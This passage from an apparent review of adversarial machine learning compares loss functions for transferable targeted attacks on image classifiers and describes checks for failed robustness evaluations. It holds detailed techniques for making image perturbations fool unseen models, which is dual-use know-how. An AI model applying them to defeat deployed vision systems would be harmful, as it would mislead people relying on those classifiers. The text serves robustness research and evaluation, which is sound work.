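Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Logit Margin Matters* that the stall can come sooner. They tracked 50 images during an attack on ResNet-50. The target logit's average lead over its 20 strongest competitors stopped growing at roughly 10, and the target and competitor logits then fell together. Rounding is still slight at that point, and sign steps ignore the gradient's size.

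Momentum could explain the earlier stall. If an attack sums raw gradients, the large early ones outweigh the tiny later ones, and the image keeps moving in an outdated direction. The momentum formula that Zhao and colleagues give avoids this by dividing each gradient by its size before adding it. Neither paper tests whether the stall depends on that division.

### Maximising the target's logit alone

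Zhao and colleagues removed the softmax and maximised z_t. The derivative of this loss with respect to z_t is always 1, whereas the derivative of −CE_t is 1 − p_t.

The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a radius of 16/255. Every attack used the same step size, momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table shows how often the victim model predicted the target class after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

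| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Target logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9% | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3% |

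Earlier studies usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, when cross-entropy and the target-logit loss still perform similarly on several model pairs. Cross-entropy gains little after 100 steps, but the target-logit loss continues to improve. On Google Cloud Vision, attacks using the target-logit loss produced the target label in 18 of 100 cases, compared with 7 for cross-entropy.

The target logit loss has little advantage over cross-entropy when transfer is easy. With several surrogates whose designs resembled the victim's, the average success rate after 100 steps was 87.7% for cross-entropy and 88.1% for the target logit loss.

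An older remedy, Po+Trip, makes the gradient grow as the model becomes more confident in the target class. It minimises the Poincaré distance between the normalised logits and the target label, which increases without limit towards the edge of a ball. A second term pushes the image away from its true class. Po+Trip had a 54.7% success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but only 14.7% in the opposite direction, which was worse than cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the growing gradients make the attack overshoot.

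A fading gradient cannot be the whole problem. The logit margin also transferred much less well than the target logit, even though its gradient, ∇(z_t − z_j) for the strongest competitor j, does not fade when there is no cut-off κ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that lowering the other classes' logits interferes with raising the target logit as far as possible.

They also found that images altered without any limit on the change began to show recognisable features of the target class. Different networks probably share such features, but the best way to lower a competing class's logit may be specific to the surrogate. In a related test, they ran the attack on a plain grey image and added the resulting pattern to all 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, patterns made with the target logit produced the target class in 65.9% of cases, compared with 20.1% for cross-entropy. This test used the same network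 to make and test each pattern, so it concerns transfer between images, not networks.

A loss without an upper limit can be hard to combine with others. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and a cropped part of it. The similarity has a fixed maximum, but the target logit can keep growing until it outweighs the similarity. The paper gives this as the reason for a disappointing gain.

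### Shrinking the logits before the softmax

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but made the target look less certain to it. Their temperature calibration divides every logit by a constant T:

−∇CE_t = (1/T) Σ p_i(T) ∇(z_t − z_i)   (sum over all classes i except t)

where p_i(T) is the softmax probability after the division. If cross-entropy normally stalls at a lead of 10, dividing the logits by 5 should postpone the stall until the lead reaches 50.

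Margin calibration divides the logits by the current gap between the two highest, z_(1) − z_(2), instead of by T. Once the target is on top, its rescaled lead is always 1, so its probability stays below 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and the weights always add up to more than about 0.27. This is the same rescaling as in Yu and Xu's MIFPE if the program treats the gap as a constant when computing the gradient.

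The table compares the weights in the running example, leaving out the common factor 1/T or its equivalent.

| Loss | Total weight, (10, 4, 1, 0) | Total weight, (20, 4, 1, 0) | Strongest competitor's share, (10, 4, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0026 | 0.00000012 | 94% |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 0.38 | 0.075 | 50% |
| Margin calibration | 0.44 | 0.49 | 47% |
| Target logit | 1 | 1 | lowers no competitor |

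Calibration therefore changes the direction as well as the size of the gradient. It divides the attack's effort among more competitors.

With a very large temperature T, all K classes have a probability of about 1/K, and the direction becomes ∇z_t minus the average gradient of all the logits. Weng and colleagues argue that this average is close to zero because the last layer's weights for the different classes nearly cancel, which makes the target logit loss the limiting case of temperature calibration. The success rate for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 42.7% at T = 1, 67.7% at T = 2, 77.8% at T = 5 and 72.3% at T = 100. The target logit loss reached 71.8%, almost the same as T = 100.

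These are their results for four pairs of networks after 300 steps, averaged over five runs. The angle loss maximises the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the target class's weights.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Target logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% | 13.9% |
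| Temperature, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Temperature, T = 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Margin calibration | 76.5% | 65.7% | 47.2% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 65.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing ordinary cross-entropy. On the first three pairs, calibration improves on the target logit loss by 3 to 6 points. VGG-16 needs a higher temperature than the other surrogates, and Weng and colleagues did not determine why the angle loss fails on it. Margin calibration has no temperature to tune and works on all four pairs.

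Weng and colleagues attribute the gains to a larger logit margin. However, Zhao and colleagues found that maximising the margin directly worked worse than maximising the target logit, whereas it should work best if the margin alone mattered. Both sets of results fit another explanation, that an attack transfers best when it mainly raises the target logit and spreads any reduction in the other logits over many classes. Comparing transfer for adversarial images that have equal margins but were made with different losses would help separate the two explanations.

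Calibration also helped an attack that trains a network to generate the altered images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased targeted success on DenseNet-121 from 78.96% to 90.55%.

### How the target's rank affects the comparison

A target class is easier to reach if the victim model already assigns it a fairly high probability. Zhao et al. and Weng et al. both varied the target's rank on the original image, from second place to last. Weng et al. followed Zhao et al.'s settings but got different results for cross-entropy.

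| Loss and source | 2nd | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues | 89.9% | 43.1% | 25.1% |
| Cross-entropy, Weng and colleagues | 77.4% | 23.7% | 7.0% |
| Target logit, Zhao and colleagues | 83.8% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| Target logit, Weng and colleagues | 83.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| Temperature, T = 10, Weng and colleagues | 89.0% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Margin calibration, Weng and colleagues | 87.4% | 51.6% | 23.0% |

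In the earlier test, cross-entropy was the best loss when the target was the second-ranked class, which is an easy target. An evaluator who tried only easy targets would therefore have picked the wrong loss for hard ones. In the later test, cross-entropy did not lead for the second-ranked class.

Margin calibration's poor result on low-ranked targets is hard to reconcile with the main test. The main test's targets were chosen at random, so they should rank around 500th on average, yet margin calibration succeeded on 76.5% of them, compared with 51.6% here. Cross-entropy shows a similar discrepancy, but the target logit and T = 10 do not. An unreported difference in the set-up may have affected those two results. Until someone repeats the test, a fixed temperature is the safer choice for hard targets.

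### What newer work adds

The networks in these comparisons are convolutional designs from 2014 to 2016. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested several losses on a wider range of victims, including four vision transformers and five defences. It again used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with 300 steps at 16/255. Averaged over the 12 victims, excluding the surrogate, the targeted success rate was 11.2% for the target logit, 11.0% for Weng and colleagues' calibrated attack and 4.3% for Po+Trip.

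Calibration thus had no advantage over the target logit in this test. Wang and colleagues write that Po+Trip improves on the logit losses, but their own figures contradict this. They did not include plain cross-entropy, so we cannot confirm from their benchmark that the newer losses still beat it. On the surrogate, the target logit succeeded on only 57.2% of images, while Po+Trip succeeded on 100%. Many of the target logit's failures may therefore have come from never reaching the target on the surrogate rather than from poor transfer.

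The strongest method in the same comparison mixes features of other images into the surrogate's hidden layers during the attack. It averaged 32.4% on the 12 victim models, so this mixing gained far more than choosing between the two logit losses.

Fine-tuning can also make up for a poor loss. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) first runs an ordinary attack, then fine-tunes the resulting image using the surrogate's intermediate features. This raised cross-entropy's success rate from 11.3% to 50.3% when transferring from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16. Weaker starting losses generally gained more. When transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy gained about 21 percentage points and the target-logit loss about 10.

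*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to seek a larger margin. It compares each victim with an idealised classifier and assumes a limit on the average difference between their margins. If the ideal margin is 0.5 and the average difference is at most 0.1, Markov's inequality implies that at most 20% of victims can fail to output the target. A larger ideal margin lowers this bound. But the theorem gives little reason to raise a logit margin from 10 to 30, because it uses the margin between probabilities, which is already almost at its maximum of 1 when the logit margin is 10.

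The case for dropping cross-entropy is weaker in untargeted transfer, where the attack maximises CE_y. This loss has no upper limit, and its gradient can vanish only before the attack succeeds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, adapt the target-logit loss to satellite and aerial images by minimising the true class's logit, z_y. They say that this avoids cross-entropy's vanishing gradient. They report an average improvement of 17.28% for one surrogate, but their method also mixes images and smooths the perturbation, so the new loss may account for only part of the gain.

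## How can an evaluator tell that the loss is at fault?

High robust accuracy can mean that the network resists attack or that the attack failed, and a poor loss is only one reason an attack might fail. A few checks, starting with the quickest, can narrow down the cause. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist for avoiding common mistakes, but warned that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. Because researchers had mostly neglected this advice, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned part of it into six automatic tests in *Indicators of Attack Failure*.

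### Zero gradients at the first step

Before running the attack, the evaluator computes the gradient of the loss at each starting image and counts the images where every component of the gradient is exactly zero. This takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Pintor and colleagues check only ten images and treat a single zero gradient, or an error in computing the gradient, as a warning.

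*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, attacks an MNIST network trained with defensive distillation, whose very large logits saturate the softmax. After 200 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size of 0.005 and a radius of 0.3, robust accuracy is still 1.00. The tutorial considers whether the steps are too small or the gradient is zero. The 200 sign steps could move a pixel value by 1.0 in total, more than three times the radius, so they are not too small. The tutorial then plots the size of the gradient at each step and traces the failure to the softmax.

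The repaired attack maximises a difference of logits and keeps every other setting. Robust accuracy falls to 0.00, and since only the loss changed, it must have been at fault. The tutorial also uses the original cross-entropy loss to attack the "teacher", the network that the distilled one was trained to imitate. These images fool both networks, so adversarial examples can be found without the distilled network's gradient. The tutorial uses only three images, but Pintor and colleagues found the same pattern on 100. Their distilled network kept 99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR.

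A zero gradient can come from the loss or from the network itself. For example, a layer that rounds pixel values has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, whatever loss the attacker maximises. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by computing the gradient of the margin loss on the same images. If it is nonzero where the cross-entropy gradient is zero, the softmax is the cause. If both are zero, the problem is earlier in the network.

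The count misses gradients that vanish later in the run and gradients that are nonzero but point the wrong way. It also misses cases where rounding removes only the true class's half of the direction.

### Rescaled logits and 64-bit numbers

Dividing all the logits by a constant can reveal that partial damage. The division doesn't change any predictions, so a large fall in robust accuracy must come from a better attack, as in Croce and Hein's experiment. A sensible constant reduces the gap between the two highest logits to about 1, the gap Yu and Xu recommend.

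Repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic is easier but fixes less, because the true class's half of the direction is still lost when the gap exceeds about 37.

A fall of only a point or two after rescaling is ambiguous, because rescaling also changes the attack's direction and can strengthen it on a network with no numerical problem. The 64-bit run can rule out rounding as the cause if the gaps are below about 36 and the result is the same in both formats, as it nearly was for TRADES. Neither test detects saturation inside the network, such as in the attention layers of a vision transformer.

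### Several losses at the same budget

The next check is to run the attack with cross-entropy, the margin loss and targeted DLR, using the same starting points and step-size rule for all three. If targeted DLR is run on nine target classes, the other two losses should get nine restarts each. The evaluator should also compare the results image by image, since the attacks may succeed on different images.

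Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven older defences, using 100 images for each. The last column gives robust accuracy after they had repaired the attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
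| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Only distillation shows the familiar pattern in which cross-entropy fails and DLR succeeds. On the two defences that reject suspicious images, DLR was much weaker than cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues found that the scores of deep neural rejection tend to be almost equal, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small. An evaluator who had replaced cross-entropy with DLR as a precaution would have overestimated the robustness of both defences.

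Agreement between losses is not proof of robustness either. Both left 12% accuracy against random input transformations, and the repaired attack left none.

The original evaluations often failed for reasons other than the loss, and the repairs changed the loss for only three of the seven defences. The ensemble's developers had used ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. For Hu and colleagues' detector, the repaired attack normalised the gradient and used twice as many steps. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, began most of their re-evaluations by constructing a better loss. The defences they studied were newer and most had already faced some form of adapted attack, so simple mistakes may have been rarer.

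### Larger radii

Robust accuracy should fall as the radius grows. If it rises, as it did in the ballot study, the attack is missing adversarial examples. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit on the radius, accuracy should reach zero.

This check can show that a result is false without a second attack. Pintor and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 for their MNIST networks. If the distilled network was one of them, as seems likely, the 99% accuracy under cross-entropy could not have been its true robust accuracy.

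The unlimited attack is a sensitive test but a poor guide to how much an evaluation overestimates robustness. Pintor and colleagues ran it on ten images for each of six published robust models, and it failed on two to ten images per model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. Yet one of the six models appears to be the CIFAR-10 model trained with extra unlabelled images, on which even elaborate searches barely improved on AutoAttack. An attack can get stuck on the way to a distant misclassified input and still find most of those close to the original image.

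An attack that succeeds at large radii may still have a faulty loss or search. For example, attacks on networks with logit squeezing succeeded at large radii but could still miss most of the errors at small ones.

### Attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who can compute gradients has more information than one who cannot, so a gradient attack should nearly always do better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking this for each image. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on more than a few images where the gradient attack failed, the gradients are probably misleading. It also recommends running at least one attack that uses only the predicted label. Such an attack needs far more queries, but it doesn't compute a loss from the logits, so a faulty loss can't make it fail.

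AutoAttack automates this check by showing a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), who describe the public ranking in *RobustBench*, added the warning because of a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for more than ten points of the drop, and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it further to 7.40%.

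The warning does not identify the loss as the cause. Square Attack selects its changes using the margin loss, which measures the true class's lead, so the natural next test is to run PGD on that loss. If PGD then succeeds on the same images, cross-entropy was at fault. If it still fails, the problem is more likely to be the gradient or the search.

A check that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. Gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomised models, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that they can be weak against randomised ensembles that mask gradients. The same paper describes networks that resist gradient attacks even though every layer is differentiable, so a search for non-differentiable layers would miss the problem.

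### Faults that resemble a bad loss

A poor loss and other poor attack settings can cause the same symptoms, so an evaluator should change one setting at a time. If an attack improves after the evaluator changes the loss and increases the step size together, the evaluator can't tell which change helped.

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated softmax | Zero gradient with cross-entropy but not with the margin loss | Divide the logits |
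| Layer without a useful derivative | Zero gradient or an error with every loss | Replace the layer's derivative with an approximation |
| Noisy gradient | Loss differs sharply between almost identical images | Average the gradient over many noisy copies |
| Too few steps | Best loss is still improving at the end | Double the number of steps |
| Bad step size | Loss zigzags, or the image hardly moves | Vary the step size and keep the loss |
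| Discarded success | Image is misclassified during the run but not at the end | Check the prediction at every step |
| Loss that leads the wrong way | Loss has levelled off and the image is still classified correctly | Try another loss or target class |

To detect too few steps, Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag the run if at least 1% of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. For example, if the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 and the last ten steps add 0.1, their share is 2.5% and the attack needs more steps. This test cannot detect a zero gradient, because a loss that never changes looks as if it has converged. The test did not flag the attack on the distilled network.

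The test for noise computes the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and flags the image if the loss differs from its original value by an average of 10% or more. The k-winners-take-all network failed this test on all ten images. Its activation function makes the loss jump, and the repair was to average the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a companion tutorial from SecML-Torch, uses the same defence and the same repair, and does not introduce a new loss function.

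Another test by the same group, *Slope* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), compares the expected and actual rise in the loss after one step. For a sign step, the expected rise is the step size times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A much smaller actual rise means that the gradient describes the loss poorly even nearby. The test cannot detect when an accurate gradient leads towards a class the attack cannot reach.

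Discarding a successful adversarial image is purely a programming fault. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD versions in four widely used libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. This fault affected 33% of images in the original attack on random input transformations. It would be especially harmful with searched losses such as BS1, which pull a misclassified image back towards the boundary.

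### Following an attack step by step

Durgule's study from August 2026 gives reasons to be cautious about diagnosing an attack from loss curves. After 20 steps of PGD, the study's two adversarially trained networks, one trained at radius 0.1 and the other at 0.2, had average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

The losses come from attacks at radius 0.1 but the accuracies come from attacks at radius 0.2, so the comparison is less striking than it seems. At radius 0.1 the two networks had 72.98% and 75.26% robust accuracy, so similar curves are unsurprising.

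The more useful measurement is the step at which each image first becomes misclassified. Durgule found that this separated the networks more clearly than the loss or the agreement between successive gradients. An evaluator could record it for several losses. If new misclassifications still appear in the last few steps, the attack needs more steps. If they stop early with one loss but continue with another, the first loss has probably stalled. Durgule used only cross-entropy, so the study does not test this comparison.

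### What papers report in 2026

Papers usually headline robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the principal metric in robustness benchmarks. Many also report results under weaker attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes a single-step attack, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a 30-step attack on the margin loss. It also reports the worst result for each image across these attacks, as the 2019 checklist advises. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four parts of AutoAttack at several radii, but on only 1,024 images.

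Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, shortens AutoAttack by leaving out FAB, cutting the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and using a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points too high, but argues that comparisons remain fair because every model faces the same attack. They are fair only if a longer attack would lower all the accuracies equally. Wang's defence gains just 0.4 points on one CIFAR-100 model, which is less than the estimated error. The defence also has a discontinuous output, which makes gradient attacks harder. To reduce this problem, Wang attacks two smoother substitutes for the network and then runs Square Attack on the real one.

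*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses ten steps and five restarts for each gradient attack, and 2,000 Square Attack queries instead of 5,000. The paper presents this evaluation as evidence against gradient masking. Ten steps are few for that purpose, since attacks at 8/255 should need roughly 100 to 1,000 according to the 2019 checklist. The paper's tests on language models omit Square Attack, so they lack the gradient-free check.

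Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. These are the shares of images broken at 8/255 as they added the attacks one by one:

| Attacks so far | Robust WideResNet | Passes per image | Network with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| With targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
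| With FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| With Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

FAB is therefore the safest part to drop. Square Attack broke another 10.9% of the images on the network with masked gradients. On an ordinary robust network it doubles the computation and breaks nothing new, but an evaluator who leaves it out to save time cannot know which kind of network they are testing.
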